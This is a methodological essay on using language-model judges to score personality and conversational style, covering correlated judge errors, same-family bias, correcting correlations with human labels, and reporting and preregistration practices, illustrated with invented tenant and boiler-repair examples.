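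The effect on a correlation depends on whether the shared error is related to the trait. Suppose 60% of the variance in each judge's scores comes from expressiveness, 20% from error that all the judges share, and 20% from error unique to that judge. If expressiveness and extraversion truly correlate at .30 and none of the error is related to extraversion, one judge's scores would give a correlation of .23, and the average of five judges would give .25. With more judges, the correlation would approach .26, still below the true .30.

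If the true correlation is zero but the shared error correlates with extraversion at .3, one judge would produce a false correlation of .13 and the panel of five would produce .15. The panel does slightly worse because averaging reduces the noise that weakens the false correlation but leaves the shared error.

### How much do judges' errors overlap?

Asking the same model several times helps little when its errors recur. Yang and colleagues estimated that the errors in repeated votes on LLMBar correlated at .944 to .972 for the Qwen3 models and at .664 to .706 for the MiniMax models. Across all the repeated-vote panels on LLMBar, predictions of accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for predictions that allowed for the correlation. With Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy was .463 with one vote, .475 with three and .482 with five.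 That model is an unusual case because it was wrong more than half the time, so five independent votes would have reduced its accuracy to about .43.

Panels of different models have more varied errors, but still far from independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested older open-weight models and recent commercial ones on choosing the better of two answers. Both studies convert the average error correlation into an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance:

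effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The first two rows of the table apply this formula to five votes from one model.

| Panel | Judges or votes | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated | 5 | .94 to .97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated | 5 | .66 to .71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | .39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | .21 | 3.5 |
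| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models | 11 | .19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the main set, and its best member, Qwen3 32B, was right on 71.8%. On another set, the panel scored 77.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of independent judges to 1.9, so choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent.

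Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli counts a judge as wrong if it disagrees with the majority of 100 people, even when the people were divided. But on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. The comparison with the best single judge also assumes that researchers know which judge is best, and they need human labels to know that.

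The strongest models made fewer errors but shared more of them. In one of the tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but together their effective number was only 1.4 independent judges. Combining commercial and open-weight models gave more independent errors, because the two groups tended to fail on different items. But the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models. Raising the effective number is therefore not a good enough reason to add weak judges, because it measures how much averaging reduces error, not how accurate the result is.

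Hossain and colleagues also warn against treating every vote as a separate observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, doing so made a difference between two systems look significant when a test with one observation per item did not. Similarly, a researcher with five judges' scores for each of 100 speakers has 100 observations, not 500.

### Judges from the same family

When a panel rates texts written by chatbots, the choice of judges can favour some chatbots over others. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers by models from the same four families. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers.

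A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because it is biased or because those answers are better. The Qwen judge looked strongly biased when measured by its preference for Qwen's answers, mainly because those answers were good. To separate bias from quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared judges. Answers from Gemma models received 54.3% of the Gemma judge's support, compared with an average of 45.9% from the other three judges, a lift of 8.4 percentage points. The lifts for the other families were between 3.4 and 7.6 points. The effect remained after statistical controls for quality, including human preferences.

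Familiarity may be part of the reason, since judges predicted text from their own family more easily. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

Using a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a balanced panel of all four families. Using judges from only one family changed between 22.1% (Qwen) and 58.3% (Gemma) of them. Most of Gemma's figure probably reflects position bias, because the Gemma judge reversed its choice on 78.8% of the pairs when the answers swapped places.

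These models are now old, and preferring an answer is not the same as scoring it higher for agreeableness. The effect also can't arise in this form when people wrote the texts. But if a study compares the personalities of chatbots from different developers, a judge from one of those developers could distort the comparison.

### The case for panels

Averaging several judges' ratings can help a great deal when their disagreements about individual texts cancel out. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), which used simulated people seeking help, estimated a reliability of .706 for one judge and .906 for the average of four. Reliability rose from .871 to .964 for personality traits and from .486 to .791 for reactance, a tendency to resist pressure from others. Panels therefore seem most useful for qualities that are hard to observe in a conversation.

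Boustanifar and Mansouri also found that averaging the scores from their seven models ranked the earnings calls reliably on most of the 13 measures. The averages were less reliable as absolute scores, with a mean coefficient of .72, but that matters little for correlations.

All these coefficients count errors that the judges share as true variation, so *Stable Personas* (2026) also compares its judges' ratings with human ratings. Three models rated simulated people for signs of ADHD. Their ratings agreed with one another at .90, and their averaged ratings agreed with those of human experts at .95 on 20 texts. With so few texts, the interval around the .95 is wide, from .57 to .99.

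In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) assigned Big Five traits to 100 chatbots. Fifteen other chatbots, playing friends, relatives or colleagues, talked with each one in five situations and then rated it on a 50-item questionnaire. The correlation between the averaged ratings and the assigned traits rose as observers were added, but mostly stopped rising after five to seven. It settled at about .85 for every trait except openness, which stayed near .60.

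All the observers in the main experiment were GPT-4o, but they played different roles and had different conversations, so averaging their ratings reduced the effect of any single relationship or conversation. The figure of five to seven observers therefore does not apply to different models rating one fixed text. A researcher with only one conversation per person may gain more from collecting further conversations than from adding judges.

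Huang and Hadfi point out that averaging doesn't remove a systematic bias. Even averaged across all 15 observers, agreeableness ratings were 0.91 points higher on a five-point scale than the chatbots' self-ratings. A constant difference like this would not change a correlation.

### The average or the spread?

For scores standardised within each judge, a panel's correlation with a trait follows directly from the individual judges' correlations:

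panel's r = average of the judges' r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)a))

Here a is the average correlation between the judges' scores. If three judges' scores correlate with each other at .50, and each judge's scores correlate with the trait at .30, the panel's score correlates with the trait at .37. The panel's correlation is also .37 if the three judges' correlations with the trait are −.10, .30 and .70. In the second case, whether a single-judge study finds a relationship depends on which judge is used, but the panel's correlation doesn't show this.

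Averaging the judges' scores makes sense when their separate correlations are similar and the judges disagree mainly about individual texts. Averaging then reduces noise and usually brings the correlation closer to its true value. If a paired bootstrap shows that the judges' correlations differ, the spread of those correlations is more informative than the average. In the boiler example, judges A and B give correlations with opposite signs, and the average of their scores gives −.20, which describes neither judge's result. The same problem arises for extraversion and emotional style in the persona study, where the three models' correlations would average −.22, although one is slightly positive.

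Judges may also interpret a construct differently, as they might with hostile jokes. The spread is again more informative than the average, because the average combines their interpretations into a mixture that neither the researcher nor the questionnaire has defined. The researcher can choose one definition and score the texts again, or report each interpretation as a separate measure.

A narrow spread of correlations across judges is weaker evidence than a wide one, because ratings from judges with the same bias can all produce nearly the same wrong correlation. A researcher needs a measurement from outside the panel, such as human codes, to detect a shared bias.

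## How can human labels correct a correlation based on model scores?

Human labels can also remove a judge's bias from a correlation, even when people label only a random subset of the texts. The judge scores every text. The researcher then measures the judge's errors in the labelled subset and uses them to correct the correlation from the full sample.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning (*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, 2023). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a closely related method for averages, regression coefficients and other estimates (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023).

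### The corrected score

In its simplest form, the method gives each text a corrected score:

corrected score = s + (R / π) × (y − s)

Here s is the judge's score and y is the human label. R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they did not, and π is the probability that the researcher selects the text for labelling. A text without a human label therefore keeps the judge's score.

Suppose the boiler study had thousands of tenants, and each conversation had a 10% chance of being selected for human coding. Judge A gave Martin a 4 for aggressiveness, and a human coder would give him a 3. His score stays at 4 unless the researcher selects his conversation, in which case it becomes 4 + 10 × (3 − 4), or −6. A score of −6 doesn't describe Martin, but over many random selections his score would average .9 × 4 + .1 × (−6), which is 3, the human label.

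The same arithmetic works however wrong the judge is, even if its errors depend on the trait. It requires the researcher to choose the texts that coders label at random. If the coders label only short or easy conversations, the judge's errors there may differ from its errors elsewhere. The researcher may sample some kinds of text more heavily than others, as long as every text has a known probability above zero of being chosen.

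Egami and colleagues usually replace s with a prediction of the human label, based on the judge's score, the trait and anything else known about the text. They fit the prediction model on other labelled texts, so a text's own label never influences its prediction. A bad prediction model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples.

Angelopoulos and colleagues start with the estimate based on the judge's scores and subtract a "rectifier", which measures how far the judge's errors have shifted that estimate. When the estimate is an average, the rectifier is the difference between the judge's score and the human label (score minus label), averaged over the labelled texts.

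### Two judges, one target

In another invented example, 5,000 people fill in an extraversion questionnaire, and two model judges score their conversations for expressiveness. Human coders label 250 of the conversations, chosen at random, on the same scale as the judges. The extraversion scores and the human expressiveness scores each have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
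| Covariance of extraversion with the judge's score (5,000 people) | .30 | .05 |
| Covariance of extraversion with human label minus judge's score (250 people) | −.10 | +.15 |
| Corrected covariance | .20 | .20 |

A researcher with only judge A would have reported a moderate relationship, and one with only judge B almost none. Judge A overrates the expressiveness of extraverts relative to introverts, and judge B underrates it. After correction both judges give .20, because

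covariance(trait, judge) + covariance(trait, human − judge) = covariance(trait, human)

The judge's scores cancel out, so with any judge the target is the covariance the researcher would have found if people had labelled all 5,000 conversations.

In real data the two results would rarely match exactly. The first covariance comes from 5,000 people and the second from 250, so the judge's scores cancel only approximately. The result might be .18 with one judge and .23 with the other.

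The precision depends mostly on the size of the judge's errors. For an average, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as the corrected estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

where n is the number of labelled texts and N the number of texts with only a judge's score. N is usually large, so the first term dominates. Covariances behave in much the same way. If the judges' scores also have a standard deviation of 1, and correlate with the human labels at .82 for judge A and .50 for judge B, the intervals are roughly .12 to .28 and .07 to .33. The 250 human labels alone would also give about .07 to .33, so judge B's 5,000 scores have added nothing.

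An even worse judge would make the interval wider than human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this with a version of prediction-powered inference that adapts to the quality of the judge's scores. Predicting the human labels from the judge's scores first has a similar effect. For judge B, doing this with a simple regression would narrow the interval to about .09 to .31. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that when a judge chooses between categories, keeping its probability for each one instead of only its top choice can also affect precision.

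An ordinary correlation computed from the corrected scores would be too close to zero, because values like Martin's −6 increase the scores' spread. In this example, judge A's corrected scores would correlate with extraversion at about .07. Their covariance with extraversion is still right, so the researcher should divide it by the standard deviations of extraversion and the human labels (both 1 here), which gives the correct correlation of .20.

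### When the judge scored both variables

Egami and colleagues designed their method for studies in which the judge scores only the outcome, but in the persona study by Wu and colleagues, models scored both the traits and the styles. Correcting such a study requires human measurements of both variables for the same random subset.

The researcher then corrects the covariance as a whole. Suppose the judge's trait and style scores have a covariance of .35 across all the texts. In the labelled subset, the covariance is .36 for the judge's scores and .22 for the human labels. The correction is .22 − .36, or −.14, so the corrected covariance is .21. The researcher must correct the two variances in the same way before calculating the correlation.

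Correcting each score separately and then multiplying them would be a serious mistake. If the same texts have both human labels, the expected product of the two corrected scores is

human trait × human style + (1/π − 1) × error in trait × error in style

If 5% of the texts are labelled (π = .05), 1/π − 1 is 19. A covariance of .02 between the judge's two errors would then add 19 × .02 = .38 to the result, so the correction would magnify the shared error it was meant to remove.

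*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) deals with machine-predicted explanatory variables and comes with software for a "Predict-Then-Debias" bootstrap.

### Why not divide by the reliabilities?

Psychologists often correct a correlation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This reverses attenuation, and it needs no human labels if the researcher estimates the reliabilities from repeated runs or several judges. But it assumes the errors are random.

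When one judge scores both variables, shared error can make the correction for reliability move the estimate further from the true correlation. In an earlier example, the true correlation was .30, both reliabilities were .6, and errors correlating at .5 raised the observed correlation to .38. Dividing by .6 gives .63, more than twice the true value. Error that depends on a questionnaire trait causes the same problem. The judge that counted greetings and nicknames as warmth produced a false correlation of .17 between warmth and extraversion, and correcting for reliability raises it to .24. Division cannot bring a false correlation to zero or restore the right sign.

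The reliability estimate is also likely to be too high, because mistakes shared across repeated runs or within a panel are counted as true variation. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, consider using one prompt's labels as an independent check on another's, as economists sometimes do with two imperfect measurements. They reject the idea because labels from different prompts are correlated, as are labels from different models with overlapping training data.

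When a judge assigns categories, researchers can correct the correlation using its false positive and false negative rates instead of reliabilities. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, found that this removed most of the bias in simulations where the errors were unrelated to the other variables. They warn that the correction can fail or inflate estimates when the errors are related to those variables. The two error rates can also differ from each other. Three GPT models mislabelled 20% to 23% of a set of social media posts overall, missing 34% to 42% of the offensive posts and wrongly flagging 14% or 15% of the others.

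Bisbee and Spirling are less worried about misclassification than Baumann and colleagues and think it will rarely overturn a conclusion. They still call for a "gold standard" sample as a check, though they would accept labels from a cutting-edge model instead of human ones. Model labels would not remove judge dependence, because the result would then depend on which cutting-edge model the researcher chose.

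### Are corrected estimates better than human labels alone?

A researcher who has paid for human labels could analyse only those. The results would be free of the judge's bias but less precise. Egami and colleagues compared the options by estimating how common each category was in 17 sets of about 500 texts. They used 100 human labels per set and an older model, Flan-UL2, as the judge. The last three columns show the typical error in percentage points for three of the sets.

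| Texts labelled for | Judge's accuracy | Judge alone | Human labels alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction helped most with misinformation, where the judge was most accurate, and hardly helped with toxicity. For emotion, the uncorrected judge's estimates had the smallest typical error, but their 95% intervals contained the right value only 67% of the time, compared with 94% after correction.

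Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested 21 remedies on their political and social texts. The remedies differed in how the researchers selected texts for human labelling, which model they used, and whether they analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or applied a statistical correction.

With 100 human labels and no model, the false-positive rate was around 10%. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left it at 30% to 38%. The two corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, cut false positives sharply. Confidence-driven inference, which samples more heavily where the model is likely to be wrong, reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

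But the corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than the uncorrected mixtures did. For example, if a mixture missed 20 of 100 real effects, a correction could miss as many as 80. The mixtures found more real effects partly because they called so many results significant, including false ones. The results from human labels alone are stronger evidence against the corrections. With 1,000 labels, analysing only those gave the best trade-off between false positives and missed effects, and an overall risk of a wrong conclusion of about 20%.

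Choosing the model that did best on the labelled texts lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. How the researchers selected texts for labelling made little difference.

Ludwig and colleagues judged corrections more favourably. They used descriptions of bills in the US Congress that trained coders had sorted by topic. In each simulation they drew 5,000 bills, had one of four GPT models label the topic, and revealed the human labels for 250. They regressed the model's labels on facts about the bill's sponsor, such as party. To correct the coefficient, they regressed the model's errors on the same facts in the 250 bills and subtracted the result, which amounts to the covariance arithmetic above.

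They repeated this 1,000 times for every combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt. The uncorrected coefficients were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. In every combination, the corrected estimates also had a smaller average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 labels.

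Precision is only one of their reasons for using a validation sample. In a separate test with financial headlines, they combined five GPT models with nine prompts, and the estimated relationship between good or bad news and later share returns changed in size and even direction. If researchers correct every version, all of them estimate the same quantity, so researchers have much less to gain from LLM hacking, the search for a model and prompt that give the desired answer.

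Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) tested design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four datasets with four annotating models in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. On average, both methods came closer to the result from a fully human-labelled dataset than a smaller set of human labels did alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on one dataset, about misinformation, it did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and they could not explain why. They did not test fewer than 200 human labels because the methods became unstable below that number.

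The number of labels may explain part of the disagreement, but Baumann and colleagues still preferred human labels alone at 1,000 labels. Their measure was also different, and a correction can reduce the average error of an estimate while still leaving many real effects short of significance. They also split tasks with many categories into yes-or-no questions, some about rare categories. If a category covers 5% of the texts, 100 labels contain only about five examples of it, very few to base a correction on. This should be less of a problem for scores from 1 to 5.

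Camuffo and colleagues suggest that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. For the 1,155 persona cards, that would be 58 to 116 labels, fewer than Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues considered safe. The number of labels matters more than the percentage, and in a study with a few hundred participants, having people label every text may be simplest.

### Human labels contain errors too

These methods treat human labels as correct, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they did the same. That assumption is hard to defend for personality and conversational style. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that even trained coders can't be expected to agree perfectly on psychological constructs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adds that human errors have a structure that comes from judgement and effort, so they aren't purely random.

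The effect of errors in the human labels depends on which variable people labelled. If they labelled the outcome and their errors are random, the corrected covariance is still right, but the correlation is too small. In the expressiveness example, if the human labels have a reliability of .64, the corrected correlation of .20 corresponds to a correlation of .20 / √.64 = .25 with expressiveness itself. If people labelled the explanatory variable, the regression coefficient shrinks as well.

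*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines the second case with 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. People often disagree about whether an advertisement is "narrative". A correction moves the model's coefficient towards the one based on human labels. That coefficient equals the true coefficient for the construct multiplied by the reliability of the human ratings. If the true coefficient is .50 and the reliability is .6, the target is .30, however many labels the researcher collects. In these data, coefficients from uncorrected model labels were sometimes closer than those from human labels to an estimate adjusted for reliability, mostly for features on which people disagreed.

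The study proposes a remedy that uses a second, independent human rater as an instrumental variable. In its simplest form, such an estimator is

coefficient = covariance(outcome, rater 2) / covariance(rater 1, rater 2)

Random errors in either person's ratings don't affect these covariances on average. In the example, if each rater's scores have a variance of 1, the numerator is .50 × .60, or .30, and the denominator is .60, so the ratio is the true .50.

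This works only if the raters' errors are unrelated to each other and the second rater's errors are also unrelated to the outcome. If both raters mistake dry humour for hostility, their shared error increases the denominator. Raising it from .60 to .70 would lower the estimate to .43. Two language models would be a poor substitute for the two human raters because models often make the same mistakes. According to the study, low human reliability also makes the correction difficult, so researchers need more labels for the constructs that people find hardest to rate.

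Another option is to have an expert check some of the human labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) applies the correction twice. Two ordinary coders label a random subset of the texts, and an expert reviews a random part of that subset. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the judge's scores. The expert can concentrate on cases where the coders disagreed, but must also review some where they agreed, because two coders can make the same mistake.

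In their simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the coders' labels contained useful information. Chew and Williams note that, for a subjective quality, the method estimates what the expert procedure would have found for all the texts. If the expert's definition of hostility is poor, the corrected correlation will still reflect that definition.

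### What counts as a reference for a trait?

Trained observers are the natural reference for behaviour in a conversation, because they can read the same words as the judge. A trait extends beyond the conversation, and at least three kinds of reference exist for it.

A questionnaire gives the person's own view, based on knowledge of many situations, but people may lack insight or want to look good. Friends, relatives and colleagues also see the person over time, though usually in only some parts of life, and they may rate generously if the person chose them. Trained observers have no personal stake, but if they see only the conversation, they can rate only the trait as it appears there. A researcher needs Martin's questionnaire or his friends' ratings to learn how agreeable he is in general, but observers are the better choice for studying how agreeable he seems to the letting agency.

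The corrected correlation depends on which human labels are used as the reference. For example, the corrected correlation between agreeableness and aggressiveness might be −.10 with self-reports and −.45 with observers' ratings, even if neither calculation contains an error. Researchers therefore have to choose the reference before seeing the results, or they have another way to search for the answer they prefer.

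A judge may also add little when the target is the average trait score. In Zhu and colleagues' study of interviews with 555 people, the best correlation between a model's trait ratings and self-report was .25. Even with ideal weighting and unlimited extra interviews, such a judge would narrow the interval around the average by only about 3% compared with the questionnaires alone, so it would be better to give more people the questionnaire.

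When observers label both the trait and the behaviour, different people should label each. Human raters show halo too, so if one person labelled both, an error shared by the two labels could replace the judge's error in the corrected correlation. Using separate groups of observers reduces this risk, but both groups may still react to the same remark in the same way. Measuring the trait with a questionnaire and the behaviour with observers would make the two sources more independent.

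For chatbots, the researcher already knows which trait the prompt assigned and needs human ratings only of the chatbot's behaviour. It would now be hard to ask the people who wrote the persona study's texts to fill in a questionnaire, but observers could rate their original conversations and posts. The corrected correlations would then describe how those people came across in writing.

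## What should a study report, and how should one with a single judge be read?

Correcting a correlation requires human labels for at least a few hundred texts, and many studies have none. A researcher without labels can still find out how much the result depends on the judge, but this mostly requires planning before scoring starts.

### A procedure, in order

1. Define the construct. Say what each point on the scale means, give an example of each, and tell the judge what to do when the text contains no evidence.
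2. Fix the prompts and the judges. Choose at least three judges from different developers, and write down the settings, the analysis and how large a difference between their correlations would matter.
3. Score a pilot of perhaps 50 texts twice with each judge. Check for unusable answers and for judges that give nearly every text the same score, and read the texts on which the judges disagree most. Revise the definition if necessary, then freeze it. Don't calculate the main correlation yet, and leave the pilot texts out of the final analysis.
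4. Score all the remaining texts with every judge and recompute the main correlation under each.
5. Report every estimate with its interval, including the paired interval for the difference between judges.
6. Store the exact model versions, dates, settings, prompts and raw outputs.

The second step covers seemingly minor details that can change the scores. Camuffo and colleagues had models rate one business venture on ten criteria from 0 to 100. When they changed the order of the criteria in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the team moved by about 12 points. In another test, models chose the business plan more likely to succeed, and telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the founder shifted its answers by 85 percentage points. These tests repeatedly used the same one or two texts, so the figures may not be typical. But a researcher who tries several orders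 or roles after seeing the correlation has several chances to get the result they want.

The last step matters because developers retire the models used as judges. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of such models gave an exact version. Researchers can't rerun a judge that has been shut down, but they can use its raw outputs to check the analysis and to compare a new judge with the old one on each text.

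The GUIDE-LLM checklist, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, covers much of what a behavioural science study should report. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed version that lists model names, access dates, settings, full prompts and whether the model could see earlier requests. It also notes that a provider may later use the same model name for a different version. The copy of the checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes an instruction to fill in the relevant parts separately for models with different purposes, which would apply to a study with one judge for the trait and another for the behaviour.

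*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends depositing all the materials together so that other teams can repeat the study on different or later models. It also asks researchers to say which findings most need that check, which in a table of 36 trait–style correlations would be the unexpected ones.

### One judge for the trait, another for the behaviour

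If judges have to score both the trait and the behaviour, a researcher can at least use a different judge for each. With three judges, there are nine ways to pair a trait score with a behaviour score, six of which use two different judges.

In the earlier example, a true correlation of .30 rose to .38 because one judge scored both variables and its errors correlated at .5. If the errors of two different judges correlate at .2, and every score still has a reliability of .6, the mixed pairs will give about .26. The gap of .12 is the part of the same-judge correlation that comes from errors peculiar to one judge, such as misreading a joke.

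Mixing judges does not remove the errors they share. Without shared error, the mixed correlation would have been .18, so .08 of the .26 still comes from mistakes both judges make. The .26 is close to the true .30 only because shared error happened to offset most of the drop caused by random error.

When a person has written more than one text, it also helps to take the two scores from different texts, so that a single remark can't influence both.

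### Committing to a judge that does not exist yet

A researcher who chooses three judges in advance could already have tried ten and picked those three for their results. Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before collecting data, doesn't prevent this, because they can try the available models before filing. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop the prompt and analysis on current models, file the plan with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Researchers then can't pick the judge for its results, because it isn't available when they file the plan.

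Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models decided whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. None should have been labelled AI-written, since chatbots weren't yet widely available. In the other, models judged which day was lower in calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The answer should have been the second day about half the time. They counted a false result as a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

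Most hacks failed on the next model (17 of 23 in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, filing their plan on 25 March 2026. xAI released Grok 4.20 six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one. Over the period they studied, the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A judge that answered at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and 44 of the 184 usable runs (24%) did. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about three-quarters of the hacks would fail anyway, which is close to what happened. The protocol evidently stops flukes, but there is less evidence that it stops a prompt that pushes many models in the same direction. For example, putting ten reviews in one prompt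 produced false results with Gemini 3 Flash and with the next two models, the second of which labelled 13% of the human reviews as AI-written.

Researchers who wait for a new model would still need to file a plan. Four of the six models released after the plan could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher could try many more than 11. The rule for choosing the model also has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and unusable answers.

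This protocol limits the researcher's freedom to choose a judge, but the study still relies on a single judge, whichever eligible model is released next. If that model wrongly rates text with exclamation marks as angry, the study's results will include that error. Researchers could also file several plans and mention only the one that worked, though registries try to prevent this. For correlations, it would be better to commit to the next eligible model from each of three developers and report all three results, though this would take longer.

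### Where the published protocols differ

Three guides to using models as annotators differ on what to decide first. They are the SILICON workflow for management research (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*), Camuffo and colleagues' protocol for business strategy, and the recommendations McLaren and colleagues drew from their comparison of political annotation choices.

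| | SILICON | Strategy protocol | Political comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of decisions | guidelines, human labels, prompt, model | construct first, then prompts, repeats and models as a set | budget, model, examples, prompt style |
| Choice of judge | the most accurate on the task | one to three model families, combined | the most accurate on the task |
| Prompt | test a few versions | use at least three wordings and combine the scores | keep the human coders' instructions |
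| If the model is withdrawn | have an open-weight backup | rescore a fixed set of texts with the replacement | use open-weight models from the start |

Cheng and colleagues first settle the labelling guidelines. Three research assistants label a sample, discuss their disagreements, refine the guidelines and label it again, until they agree well enough on their first pass through new texts. In six tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher in Cohen's kappa with the refined guidelines than with a first draft. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the people who supplied the labels had also followed the refined guidelines. Still, this is the advice most worth copying in personality research, where judges often disagree because the definitions are too loose.

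The evidence on prompts conflicts. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically detectable benefit from moving the guidelines to a different part of the prompt, and suspect that detailed guidelines leave little for the prompt to improve. McLaren and colleagues found that prompt styles had erratic effects. On one task, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its F1 from .57 to .23, while asking it to reason step by step raised it to .64. They therefore leave prompt styles until last, and want researchers who revise a prompt to report its accuracy on labelled texts not used in the revisions.

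Camuffo and colleagues would rather average over such choices than choose one. They recommend combining three to five wordings, 20 repeats and two model families into one final rating per text, which takes 120 to 200 ratings of every text. Many of these are repeats, which don't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Their minimum is 30 ratings per text from one model, so a study could meet it and never discover that its result depends on the judge. Three judges giving each text one rating would be more informative for a correlation.

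SILICON's backup test has a similar gap. For every task where a closed model performed best, there was also an open-weight model whose accuracy was not detectably different. But a few hundred texts may be too few to reveal a real difference, and two equally accurate judges can make mistakes on different people. A researcher who wants a backup model for measuring a correlation should check that both models give similar correlations.

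The guides and *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) also differ on what to do without trustworthy human labels. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using models for constructs whose validity is contested and on which experts disagree, which might rule out a good deal of personality research. Hansen tests whether a model can reconstruct a passage from its labels without losing the meaning. That may suit the news articles in Hansen's study, but a single agreeableness score of 4 preserves almost nothing of a conversation. Even a good reconstruction wouldn't show that the score matches what the person is like elsewhere.

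### Three judges, three correlations

In an invented study, 300 tenants fill in an agreeableness questionnaire and then discuss repairs with a letting agency. Three judges rate each tenant's compliance, meaning how readily the tenant goes along with the agency's requests. The judges' compliance scores correlate with one another at .60.

| Judge | Correlation with agreeableness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
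| A | .28 | .17 to .38 |
| B | .19 | .08 to .30 |
| C | −.04 | −.15 to .07 |

With judge A alone, the researcher would have reported that agreeable tenants are more compliant, with a p-value far below .001. The results from A and B differ by .09 (paired interval −.01 to .19), so they may well agree. Those from A and C differ by .32 (.22 to .42), and those from B and C by .23 (.13 to .33).

| Claim | Do the data support it? |
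|---|---|
| Agreeable tenants are more compliant. | No. It holds only with some judges' ratings. |
| Two judges out of three show it, so it is probably real. | No. A and B may share an error. |
| Agreeableness and compliance are unrelated. | No. That would mean trusting C over A and B for no stated reason. |
| Judge C reverses the relationship. | No. Its interval includes zero. |
| Judge A gives a stronger relationship than judge B. | Not clearly. |
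| Whether a relationship appears depends on the judge. | Yes. |

The researcher could write: "More agreeable tenants received higher compliance ratings from judge A (r = .28, 95% interval .17 to .38) and judge B (.19, .08 to .30), but not from judge C (−.04, −.15 to .07). The result depends on the judge, and we have no human ratings to show which judge is most accurate."

Averaging the three judges' scores would give a correlation of .17, with an interval from .06 to .28. That is statistically significant, but it hides judge C's result. The interval also includes only the uncertainty from the choice of tenants. If the three judges were a random sample of all the judges the researcher might have used, the interval for the average judge's correlation would run from about −.27 to .55. That interval is so wide because three judges are far too few to estimate what a typical judge would find, even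 though they are enough to reveal a problem.

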